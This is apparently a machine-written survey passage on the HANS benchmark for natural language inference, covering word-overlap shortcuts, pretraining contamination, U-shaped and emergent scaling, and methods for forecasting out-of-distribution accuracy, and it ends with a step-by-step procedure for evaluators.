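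One cause is a preference for a particular answer, which lowered Muse Glimmer's score. Another is ambiguity in MNLI. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 Llama 3.1 405B predictions that counted as errors and found that every pair was somewhat open to interpretation. If the HANS curve were extended to such models, its horizontal axis would therefore measure answer habits and labelling conventions.

### Leakage into pretraining data

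HANS has been public since 2019, so a high score could come from exposure to its sentences or templates. Madaan and colleagues looked for eight-token sequences (tokens are words or pieces of words) shared by the test examples and the pretraining data of two Llama-style models they had trained themselves. They found almost none for HANS. Many MNLI examples overlapped with the data, but removing them hardly changed accuracy.

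The check is weaker for HANS than for MNLI because many HANS sentences have fewer than eight words. For these, a match has to span both the premise and the hypothesis, so a copy that formats the pair differently could escape detection. A model could also learn the templates from similar sentences with other nouns and verbs. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* reports that contamination tests on OPT and OLMo2 were mostly inconclusive but showed no sign of outright memorization.

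Training directly on HANS shows how much exposure to it could affect a model's score. Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *C2PO*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, on correct and biased chains of reasoning from several datasets, including HANS. The model then scored 99.6% on HANS pairs outside the training data. Because the model had trained on the same kinds of sentence, this score is weak evidence of out-of-distribution accuracy. Another training method in the same comparison left the model at 51.2%, so exposure alone didn't guarantee high accuracy.

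For MNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis have stronger evidence against memorization. They removed words from sentence pairs or changed the word order, then tested whether models were more accurate on pairs whose premises occur in a public pretraining corpus. Only seven of 80 comparisons on MNLI and Adversarial NLI showed a reliable difference, and those went in both directions. They also removed nouns from new pairs that no model could have seen, and all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the pairs that imitated MNLI's style than on those that did not. Surface cues explain these results better than memorization of the test does.

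The same approach would suit HANS. Researchers could fill the old templates with new vocabulary and add constructions that HANS lacks. If a model did well on the original sentences but not on those with new vocabulary, it would likely have memorized the originals. If it did poorly only on the new constructions, it would probably have learned the templates.

### Current standing on HANS

There are no known published HANS results for the leading frontier models of late 2026, and none broken down by template for any recent reasoning model. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7 on MNLI but not on HANS, and they leave open whether word overlap still influences such models.

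The closest result for a reasoning model comes from Feng and colleagues, who measured 57.1% accuracy on the lexical-overlap group for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B without further training. The same setup gave 60.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which is low for a model trained to reason about mathematics. The prompt or the scoring may therefore have hidden much of the model's ability.

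GPT-4 reached about 90% on HANS in 2024, and the larger of Delaunay's decision models did about as well on a small sample. Frontier models could well match or exceed this level, since they are much stronger in other respects. They are least certain to do so on the subsequence non-entailments, which were GPT-4's weakest group with every prompt.

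## Comparison with U-shaped scaling and emergent abilities

Researchers have found curves like the one for HANS when plotting the accuracy of large language models against their size. Some curves stay near chance over a wide range of sizes and then climb, while others fall before they rise. Two explanations of those curves may also apply to HANS, namely that an easier task misleads the models and that the metric gives a misleading picture of their performance.

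### Emergence, inverse scaling and U-shaped scaling

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Accuracy stays close to random up to some scale and then rises well above chance. On a set of problems in three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, for example, GPT-3 models score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then their accuracy jumps at about 2 × 10²² operations, which corresponds to 13 billion parameters. The accuracy of Google's LaMDA models jumps at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

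Inverse scaling means that accuracy on a task falls as models improve at their original training objective. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find such tasks and gave prizes to 11 of 99 submissions (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). One winning task, Redefine, gives familiar symbols a new meaning. For example, a model may be told to treat numbers as text and asked for the first digit of "998+109". The right answer is 9, but a model that does the addition gets 1107 and answers 1.

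U-shaped scaling means that accuracy falls as models grow to a certain size, then rises as they grow further. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. The largest PaLM model had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Six tasks showed U-shaped scaling, four still showed inverse scaling, and one improved with size throughout.

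| Task | PaLM, 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |

In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. In the ten solved examples in the prompt, good bets always win and bad bets always lose. In the test question, a man with a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of earning 5 dollars wins. The 8-billion-parameter model usually judges such bets by their outcome, while the largest model usually gives the right answer.

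Each curve has only four points. The smallest PaLM model was trained on 40 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for the others, so the left end of each curve reflects a difference in training data as well as model size.

### The distractor-task explanation

Both papers explain the U-shaped curve with a "distractor task", an easier task that resembles the intended one but often has a different answer. Small models can do neither task and score near chance. Mid-sized models can do only the distractor task, so they are consistently wrong. The largest models do the intended task. Wei, Kim and colleagues call this hypothesis speculative and did not test it.

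*Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of it with NeQA, a set of negated questions with two answer options. For example, a model has to complete "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog" or "pigeon". Someone who overlooks the "not" picks "dog", and the better they know their animals, the more often they make this mistake.

Zhang and colleagues measured the two skills separately. Accuracy on the original questions rose roughly in a straight line with model size. The ability to tell negated questions from the originals stayed low at first and then rose steeply. In a simplified version of their account, a model knows the answer to a share *a* of the original questions and takes the negation into account on a share *r* of them. If the two are independent,

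$$\text{NeQA accuracy} = r\,a + (1-r)(1-a)$$

When *r* is 0, raising *a* from 60% to 90% lowers NeQA accuracy from 40% to 10%, even though neither skill gets worse. If *r* then rises to 1, accuracy rises to 90%.

Better prompts moved the steep rise to smaller models. The GPT-3 models showed inverse scaling with a plain prompt, U-shaped scaling with an added hint, and steady improvement with worked examples that included reasoning. The three shapes may therefore be parts of the same curve. Zhang and colleagues selected questions whose original versions showed clear improvement with model size, which makes the initial fall in accuracy easier to see.

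### A U-shape hidden in the HANS average

On HANS, the distractor task is to check whether the premise contains the words of the hypothesis, and the intended task is to work out what the premise implies. Under the HANS scoring rule, non-entailment accuracy could follow a U-shaped curve while the overall score stays flat. This inference needs checking against scores for each label.

Suppose a model guesses evenly among the three labels on a share *g* of the pairs, follows the shortcut on a share *s*, and works out the right answer on a share *t*, with the same shares in both halves of HANS. A guess is right on two thirds of the non-entailments and one third of the entailments. The accuracies are

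$$\text{entailment} = t + s + \tfrac{g}{3}, \qquad \text{non-entailment} = t + \tfrac{2g}{3}, \qquad \text{overall} = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

| Model | Entailment accuracy | Non-entailment accuracy | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on every pair | 33 | 67 | 50 |
| Half guessing, half shortcut | 67 | 33 | 50 |
| Shortcut on every pair | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Half shortcut, half correct inference | 100 | 50 | 75 |
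| Shortcut on a tenth, correct inference on the rest | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The overall score on HANS depends only on *t*, because a model that moves from guessing to the shortcut loses exactly as much accuracy on the non-entailments as it gains on the entailments. On NeQA, a model that overlooks the negation gets every question wrong, so its overall accuracy falls. Accuracy would also fall on a version of HANS with only non-entailments.

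The starting point of 67% is an average. A single classifier with random weights may give nearly every pair the same label. It would then score close to 0% or 100% on the non-entailments, depending on the label. Modus Tollens, a test of logical inference, has the same weakness because "Yes" is always the right answer. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the scores on this test, which are typically near 100% or 0%, to this imbalance. PaLM's drop from 100% to 0% could therefore just be a change in its default answer.

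### Evidence for the fall and the rise

The bottom of the U is well supported. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) tested a model designed to capture only word overlap, which recognized none of the HANS non-entailments. The smallest BERT in *Learning from others' mistakes* does almost the same, scoring 99.8% on the entailments and 0.4% on the non-entailments, although it scores only 66.9% on MNLI. Its confident errors also reflect the shortcut. Of 1,000 training pairs that it got wrong with high certainty, it wrongly labeled 51% as entailments, and most of those had at least five words in common between premise and hypothesis. In the same study, BERT-base gets 26.7% of the HANS non-entailments right.

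Fully fine-tuned encoders of increasing size therefore show the bottom and the right arm of the U, but no left arm. Models weaker than these might show one. Bhargava and colleagues tested Siamese networks, which encode the premise and the hypothesis separately before comparing them. With the encoder's weights fixed, the BERT-base version scored 51.4% on MNLI and 50.7% on HANS. The flat segment thus extends well below BERT-tiny's 64.5% on MNLI, but the overall HANS score can't show whether this network mostly guesses or mostly follows the shortcut.

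Rajaee and colleagues, who varied the amount of training, provide better evidence of a fall in accuracy. So does *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, for chat models given three MNLI examples in the prompt.

| What changes | Non-entailment accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|
| NLI training of BERT: none, 32 examples, all of MNLI | 53 → 3 → 29 |
| Model: Llama-2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, then GPT-4 | 56 → 24 → 3 → 88 |

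Both rows have the predicted shape, but neither is a well-controlled test. Rajaee and colleagues used a prompt for the first two scores, so the third may come from a different setup. GPT-4 belongs to a different model family from Llama-2, and the smallest Llama model also got many entailments wrong. The fall in the second row resembles Hindsight Neglect, because a few solved examples can fit both the shortcut and the intended task.

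The closest test with early checkpoints uses an artificial shortcut. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* added a digit to the hypothesis in 30% of the MNLI training pairs. Each digit stood for a label and matched the true label in 60% to 90% of these pairs, depending on the experiment. Early in fine-tuning, BERT-base reached 100% accuracy on test pairs with the correct digit and dropped to almost 0% on pairs with a wrong one.

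This is direct evidence of a fall within one training run, but not of a later rise. The fall was clearer when the digit was correct more often in training. At 90%, the highest rate tested, the digit was about as reliable as complete word overlap is in MNLI. But a digit is much easier to detect than word overlap, so the fall on HANS may be slower.

Higher accuracy on the non-entailments is evidence of better inference only if accuracy on the entailments stays high. In an extreme case from *Learning from others' mistakes*, which used BERT-medium as the weak model in a product of experts, the main model got 97% of the HANS non-entailments right but only 3% of the entailments, and scored 28% on MNLI.

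### The dispute over metrics

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that emergence usually comes from the choice of metric. Suppose a model has to produce an answer of *L* digits and gets each digit right with probability *p*. If the digits are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer is

$$\text{accuracy} = p^{L}$$

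For a five-digit answer, raising *p*, the probability of getting each digit right, from 50% to 70% and then 90% raises the accuracy on the whole answer from 3% to 17% and then 59%. Accuracy makes this progress look like a sudden jump, but the expected number of wrong digits falls in equal steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with multiplication and addition problems. Accuracy on long answers rose sharply with model size, but a measure of how many digits were wrong improved smoothly. More test questions showed that even the smaller models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. When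 Schaeffer and colleagues scored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities themselves, the jumps in its performance disappeared.

Wei, Tay and colleagues had already considered this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability of the correct answer rose even among small models whose accuracy stayed near random. They consider the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation, because emergent abilities also appear on classification tasks, which have no partly correct answers.

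Later replies describe thresholds that appear under continuous metrics as well. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve once pretraining loss fell below a certain value. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, whatever the metric. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metrics explain only some cases of emergence, since sharp transitions also occur in continuous measures and inside networks during training.

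HANS accuracy counts only the top label, so it is the kind of metric Schaeffer and colleagues criticize. The earlier calculation with margins showed that this can account for much of the bend, but probably not all of it. Their point about multiplying accuracy over digits does not apply, since each HANS pair needs only one decision. The test set is also large enough to measure very low accuracy, since 0.4% of its 15,000 non-entailments is still about 60 correct answers.

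A third point in their argument, that testing too few large models can make a smooth rise look abrupt, does apply. Bhargava and colleagues tested no BERT model between 110 and 340 million parameters, the range where HANS accuracy rises most.

The metric argument also does not easily explain a fall in performance. On a single pair, a threshold can hide or exaggerate a change in the model's probabilities, but it can't reverse the direction. McKenzie and colleagues judged the contest tasks by the probability of the correct answer, so inverse scaling does not depend on counting right and wrong answers. If the distractor account holds for HANS, the margins on non-entailments should fall as models learn the shortcut and then rise, whereas they would rise from the start if a threshold were hiding steady improvement.

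### Pretraining loss, question difficulty and random seeds

A threshold in pretraining loss could explain why BERT-large does much better on HANS than BERT-base, but not why a different trainer raised BERT-base's HANS accuracy by 15 points, since both BERT-base results start from the same pretrained network. At most, pretraining loss affects how easily fine-tuning can teach a model to use word order.

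The pattern on HANS more closely resembles the effect of mixing easy and hard questions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions in six datasets by difficulty and scored each group with a variant of the Brier score. As scale increased, performance on the hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easy questions rose, fell and then rose again. The early changes roughly cancelled, so the average stayed flat until both groups improved together. On HANS, the entailments are the easy questions and the non-entailments are the hard ones. Their early changes cancel exactly in the simple model above, but the later rise has to come almost entirely from the non-entailments, because accuracy on the entailments is already near 100%.

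Averaging over runs can also hide a mixture of runs that fail and runs that succeed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into one group that mostly failed and another that mostly succeeded. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained visible under a continuous score based on the loss.

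They found the same split in Qwen2.5 models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU data, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the required format. With 10%, the runs split into two groups, and above 20%, all of them scored around or above chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with 10%. The larger model needed less relevant training data, much as better-pretrained encoders seem to need fewer counterexamples.

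The 100 BERT-base runs of McCoy and colleagues do not appear to split into failures and successes. Their accuracy on lexical-overlap non-entailments ranges from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. If every run had scored either 5% or 55%, the standard deviation would be about 25 points, so many runs must lie in between. Juneja and colleagues found two loss-surface groups, but the groups' scores overlap, which is compatible with this spread. A clearer split might still appear in a model slightly smaller or larger than BERT-base.

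Zhao and colleagues also describe a counting task on which average accuracy falls over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeed, even though the average accuracy of the successful runs keeps rising. A U-shaped curve in average non-entailment accuracy on HANS could arise in the same way, so testing the distractor account requires the scores of individual runs.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the change inside the network that causes a jump in performance. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with saved checkpoints, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. The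 probability of the correct next number, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then jumped at a different point in each run that learned the task.

The jump coincided with new attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others. The checkpoint just before the jump gained most of the improvement when the patterns of up to 16 attention heads were copied into it from just after the jump. A similar experiment could use two of McCoy and colleagues' BERT-base runs, one that detects when the subject and object are swapped and one that does not. If copying attention patterns from the better run corrected the other's answers, it would show what the better run had learned.

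### Fine-tuning and the horizontal axis

Most examples of emergence come from prompted models, which receive no further training on the task. Models tested on HANS have usually been trained on nearly 393,000 MNLI pairs that reward the shortcut, which probably explains why even the smallest fine-tuned BERT is already at the bottom of the U. A flat score is also weak evidence that a model lacks the capacity for the task, since ESIM went from 50% to 100% on HANS after training on similar sentences.

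The horizontal axis differs too. Developers choose a model's size and can estimate its training compute in advance, but they learn its MNLI accuracy, like its HANS accuracy, only after fine-tuning. However, Wei, Tay and colleagues plot emergence against perplexity on ordinary text as well as compute, and suggest treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables.

HANS accuracy also stays flat and then rises when plotted against model size instead of MNLI accuracy. With the HuggingFace trainer, a 25-fold increase in parameters from BERT-tiny to BERT-base adds 4 points on HANS, while a threefold increase from BERT-base to BERT-large adds 18. Per tenfold increase in parameters, the gain is about 3 points in the first case and 37 in the second. By the definition of Wei, Tay and colleagues, HANS accuracy could count as an emergent ability within the BERT family. But the threshold is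 not a fixed size, because accuracy starts to rise at a smaller size with the Lightning trainer, and ALBERT-base passes the threshold with far fewer parameters.

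## Forecasting failures that MNLI accuracy does not reveal

MNLI accuracy is almost no help in predicting the rise on HANS. Testing only models on the flat segment could not have shown whether stronger ones would improve soon, late or never. The same problem arises with any shortcut that fails on very few training examples. An evaluator may want to predict how an existing model will do on new, unlabelled data, or how a stronger model will do before it is trained.

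### Extrapolating from either side of the bend

Suppose a forecaster has the HuggingFace scores of Bhargava and colleagues for the five BERT models from tiny to base. The least-squares line through them is

$$\text{HANS} \approx 39.0 + 0.163 \cdot \text{MNLI}$$

At RoBERTa-large's MNLI accuracy of 90.3%, the straight-line fit predicts 53.7% on HANS, but the measured score was 80.0%. The usual 95% prediction interval, 48% to 59%, also misses this score because it accounts for scatter around a straight line but not for a bend.

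Converting HANS scores into implied margins improves the forecast only a little. With BERT-tiny left out, a line fitted to the other four models' margins predicts about 58% for RoBERTa-large. Forecasts can also fail for the next model up. With the Lightning trainer, a line through the four miniature BERTs predicts 53% for BERT-base, which scored 69%.

Adding BERT-large to the data can make the forecast too high instead. A line through BERT-base and BERT-large, again with the HuggingFace trainer, predicts 109% accuracy for RoBERTa-large.

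A high MNLI score does not prove that a model has stopped using the shortcut. RoBERTa-base with adapters scored 86.3% on MNLI but 57.2% on HANS. Bhargava and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large with adapters on only 1,024 MNLI pairs. A varied sample gave 85% on MNLI and 57.5% on HANS, while a random sample gave 80.7% and 67.8%. The paper's wording leaves the order of these figures slightly unclear, but only this reading fits its conclusion that varied samples help on MNLI and not on HANS. Anyone who chose between these two models by MNLI accuracy would have picked the one that does worse on HANS.

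Results on other test sets can encourage the second mistake. *GLUE-X* found a linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy in most cases, but it tests MNLI-trained models on MNLI's mismatched genres, SNLI and the SICK corpus. It uses HANS only for models trained on a different entailment corpus. A linear relation on the first three sets is little reason to expect one on HANS.

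### Held-out counterexamples from MNLI

The most direct early sign would be accuracy on MNLI's own counterexamples, since models learn from these pairs not to rely on word overlap. Measuring it needs no new labels, but the development set has too few counterexamples for a precise estimate. If they are as common there as in the training set, its 20,000 pairs contain about 13 by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's count, or 37 by Tu and colleagues' count. The standard error of an accuracy near 50% would then be between 8 and 14 percentage points.

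An evaluator could test on every counterexample in the training set by dividing them into five groups and fine-tuning five models, each without one group. Each model then predicts the labels of the group it did not train on, and still trains on 80% of the counterexamples. With 261 to 727 pairs, the standard error falls to between 2 and 3 points. The evaluator should score the pairs with an extra negation separately, because a model can get those right while still relying on the shortcut.

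Accuracy on natural counterexamples in MNLI can forecast accuracy on HANS only if it starts to rise earlier or at the same time. The late learning that Tu and colleagues observed fits this, since both accuracies levelled off around the tenth epoch. But accuracy on the MNLI pairs can be far higher than on HANS, as it was in Joshi and colleagues' data. A forecaster should use only pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, because pairs with nearly complete overlap are much easier.

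Margins on such pairs might improve before any answers change, though this isn't guaranteed. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found jumps on the question-answering benchmarks MMLU and CommonsenseQA even when they scored models by the probability of the correct answer.

### Agreement between models

Other methods try to estimate accuracy from new data without labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use the share of examples on which two models give the same answer. They found that where accuracies on old and new data lie on a straight probit line, agreement between neural networks lies on nearly the same line:

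$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{\text{out}}) \approx a \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{\text{in}}) + b$$

An evaluator measures agreement for many pairs of models, estimates *a* and *b*, and applies them to each model's in-distribution accuracy. A refined version also uses each model's own agreement with the others on the new data. Both versions require at least three models, and checkpoints from a single training run can be enough.

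The method has a built-in check, because agreement should stop being linear when accuracy does. The R² columns in this table measure how well a straight line fits, and the last column gives the refined version's average error in points of accuracy.

| New data | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a new CIFAR-10 test set | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 |
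| Wildlife cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 |

Most of these networks had long training runs from scratch, which gave them time to develop different errors. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained network are more alike. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways to make them differ: different starting weights for the classifier, a different order of the training data, and a different random subset of the training data. Only different starting weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two, the models agreed too much on the new data.

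Agreement among a mixed collection of fine-tuned GPT, OPT and Llama models predicted NLI accuracy well, with errors of about 0.5% of the true accuracy on MNLI's mismatched genres and 2% to 3% on SNLI. As with *GLUE-X*, neither test set was built to make a shortcut fail. According to the paper, agreement does not reliably predict accuracy for pretrained models without fine-tuning, so the method is unsuitable for many uses of large language models.

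### When models share a shortcut

Agreement is informative only to the extent that models make different errors. On HANS, it can take any value while accuracy stays at 50%:

| Two models | Accuracy of each | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both always answer "entailment" | 50 | 100 |
| Both guess, independently | 50 | 50 |
| One always answers "entailment", the other never does | 50 | 0 |
| Both are always right | 100 | 100 |

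Unlabelled data cannot separate the first row from the last, and models on the flat segment are close to the first row.

Agreement figures from Sellam and colleagues suggest how large the error is. Their BERT-base models agreed almost as often on HANS as on MNLI, whether or not they shared a pretraining run. A probit line through the averages for these two cases forecasts 81% accuracy on HANS from 84% on MNLI, but published HANS averages for BERT-base range from 51% to 69%. Any two points lie on a line, so this calculation can't show whether the built-in check would have failed. If it had, the evaluator would have known to distrust the forecast but not that it was too high.

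Newer models may make the problem worse. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports excess agreement of 0.056 for two 2024 models and 0.178 for two 2026 models. Agreement with human readers grew at a similar rate, so some of the increase reflects better answers. The study did not test whether agreement is useful for forecasting, but its results suggest that independent errors are becoming harder to find.

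A simpler check works even when every model shares the shortcut, provided the evaluator knows roughly how common each label is. If half the pairs are entailments and a model answers "entailment" on 98% of them, at least 48% of its answers must be wrong. In general, if π is the true share of entailments and *q* the share of "entailment" answers,

$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - |q - \pi|$$

Even without labels for individual pairs, this bound would have shown that nearly all the models on the flat segment were failing. It cannot show that a model is accurate, because a model that gives both answers equally often could have any accuracy.

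### Confidence thresholds

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that requires only one model. The method sets a confidence threshold on labelled in-distribution data so that the share of examples above it equals the model's accuracy. For a model with 84% accuracy on MNLI, 84% of the development pairs exceed the threshold. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of new examples above the same threshold.

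The average error was 0.8 points on new versions of ImageNet. On four image datasets whose test classes contained unfamiliar subgroups, such as new breeds of a known animal, it was between 6.6 and 18.3 points.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Unlabelled data show which sentences occur but not how the labels depend on them, and two distributions can have the same sentences but different labels. Without an assumption about that dependence, estimating a classifier's accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier.

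The method has been analysed in an artificial case that resembles HANS. One feature always determines the label, and a second, spurious feature usually matches the label. A linear classifier uses both features and makes errors only when they conflict and the first feature is weak. The method then predicts accuracy correctly however often the features conflict in the new data, because the labelled data already contain conflicts and all the errors used to set the threshold come from those conflicts.

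On MNLI, by contrast, a model with 84% accuracy gets about 3,200 of the 20,000 development pairs wrong, and at most a few dozen of these can be complete-overlap counterexamples, so the confidence threshold depends almost entirely on other kinds of error. If a model is confident when it follows the shortcut, as Delaunay's smallest decision model was on HANS, most of its errors will lie above the threshold and count as correct. Garg and colleagues also found that the estimate can be too high when the reliable feature has a narrower range in the new data, and HANS changes the grammar of the sentences as well as the link between overlap and label.

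### A test that includes HANS

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, tested estimators of this kind on BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI. Their test sets included HANS, five stress tests, SNLI and SICK. They also proposed a new method, which has three steps:

1. Label the new data with the model's own answers.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained network on those answers.
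3. Measure how far its weights end up from those of a copy fine-tuned on the original training data. A larger distance should mean more errors.

The table gives the R² between each method's score and the true error across test sets. For comparison, the first column has results for three image classifiers on distorted CIFAR-100 pictures.

| Method | CIFAR-100, mean | MNLI, BERT | MNLI, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
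| Average confidence | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Agreement of two models | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Confidence threshold | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Distance between weights | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

All four methods do much worse on the language data, and agreement does worst on average. Errors shared by fine-tuned models on challenge sets could explain this, but the R² covers all the test sets together, so HANS may not be the cause. The plain agreement method used here also omits the line of Baek and colleagues. Even a high R² would not show that a method predicts accuracy well, because a score can rank test sets correctly and still be far off on each one.

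### Small fine-tuning runs as a forecast

None of these estimators can predict a model that does not exist yet. Snell and colleagues take up that problem for tasks on which all current models are at chance when given a few examples in the prompt. They found that fine-tuning on the task moves the start of the rise to weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves it further. They describe performance as flat down to some pretraining loss and rising in a straight line below it:

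$$\text{performance} = A \cdot \max(E(D) - L,\ 0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Here *L* is the model's pretraining loss, *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *E*(*D*) is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. They fit the other constants to many small runs, then lower *D* to the number of examples in the prompt to predict when ordinary prompting will start to work.

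Checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters were used to predict the start of the rise in accuracy for models with 7 and 13 billion. The predictions were accurate on all four tasks, but they were short-range.

| Task | Extra training compute covered by the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
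| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base and was pretrained on the same text, so it needs roughly three times the compute. That increase is within the range for two of the four tasks. RoBERTa-large, which was also pretrained on ten times as much text, is far outside that range.

None of the four tasks tests a shortcut. To adapt the method to HANS, a researcher could fine-tune each small BERT on MNLI with different numbers of added counterexamples. For each number, they would find the model size at which non-entailment accuracy starts to rise, then extrapolate to zero added pairs. This is plausible because Warstadt and colleagues found that models with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples. The added pairs should be ordinary sentences, because even ESIM reached 100% after training on the HANS templates. The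 fine-tuning software and number of epochs should also stay fixed, since changing them can move BERT-base's HANS score by 15 points at the same pretraining loss.

Juneja and colleagues found that barriers in the training loss between runs also help to predict HANS accuracy, so measuring them needs no held-out data. They suggest that connections between models early in fine-tuning may predict which shortcut the final models use, but the evidence for this comes only from question paraphrases. Learning which group of models is better still requires testing at least one model from each group on labelled data, and the approach does not help where runs form no clear groups, as with RoBERTa.

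### Choosing a model by in-distribution accuracy

Selecting the run with the best MNLI accuracy can mean discarding one that does better on HANS. If MNLI accuracy does not predict which of McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT-base runs do better on HANS, selecting by it yields an average accuracy of 28% on the lexical-overlap non-entailment examples and usually discards the run that scores 55%.

Teney and colleagues show that choosing a model by its in-distribution accuracy can be worse than choosing at random. They retrained the last layer of image classifiers on tissue slides, adding a penalty that pushed 24 copies to rely on different features. Many of the resulting models, which ordinary training seldom finds, had lower in-distribution accuracy but higher accuracy on slides from a new hospital. For some pretrained networks, the two accuracies first rose together, then moved in opposite directions.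 On two other datasets, one of bird photographs and one of research papers from different years, the epoch with the best in-distribution accuracy was often not the best for the shifted data.

In a linear regression model, adding a feature that predicts the target only in the training distribution lowers the in-distribution loss, but it raises the loss on new data if the feature's link to the target changes enough. Word overlap could be such a feature in MNLI, although MNLI and HANS accuracy are positively related overall across pretrained models of different strength.

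A study that keeps only the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy can't detect a negative relation between that accuracy and accuracy on new data, because it has discarded the models that would show it. Teney and colleagues give the example of a benchmark whose creators tuned every method for in-distribution accuracy, got 98% to 99% for all of them, and reported no correlation with accuracy on new data.

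### A procedure for evaluators

Unlabelled estimators are most attractive when labels are expensive, but a small labelled sample settles more than any of them. With 100 pairs of each label, the 95% margin of error on each half is at most about 10 points. That is enough to tell a model that gets 10% of the non-entailments right from one that gets 50%. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. **Count the counterexamples.** For each suspected shortcut, count the training examples on which it fails. If there are only a few hundred in 393,000, ignore in-distribution accuracy as evidence about that shortcut.
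2. **Hold them out in turn.** Measure accuracy on these examples with the five-group method, for several model sizes, and record margins as well as answers.
3. **Check the balance of answers.** Run the models on unlabelled target data and apply the bound. If agreement or confidence suggests high accuracy and the bound does not, trust the bound.
4. **Label a small sample.** Spread the pairs over as many constructions as possible, since pairs built alike tend to be right or wrong together, and report both labels separately.
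5. **Choose models on that sample.** Keep several seeds and checkpoints with similar MNLI accuracy, pick the best on half of the sample, and report its score on the other half.
6. **Forecast a short way ahead.** Vary the number of counterexamples across small models to estimate where the rise will start, and give no forecast beyond two to four times the compute of the largest model tested.

The procedure works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of. If a model relies on a pattern that nobody has listed, neither the counts nor the sample will contain the right examples. If a shortcut has no counterexamples in the training data, there is nothing to measure in the second step, and the sixth would have to rely entirely on artificial pairs.

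A sample can also leave out a construction that the model fails on. Among McCoy and colleagues' BERT-base runs, the one that did best on swapped subjects and objects still failed on nearly all the misleading passives. An evaluator whose sample had swaps but no passives could have approved it.
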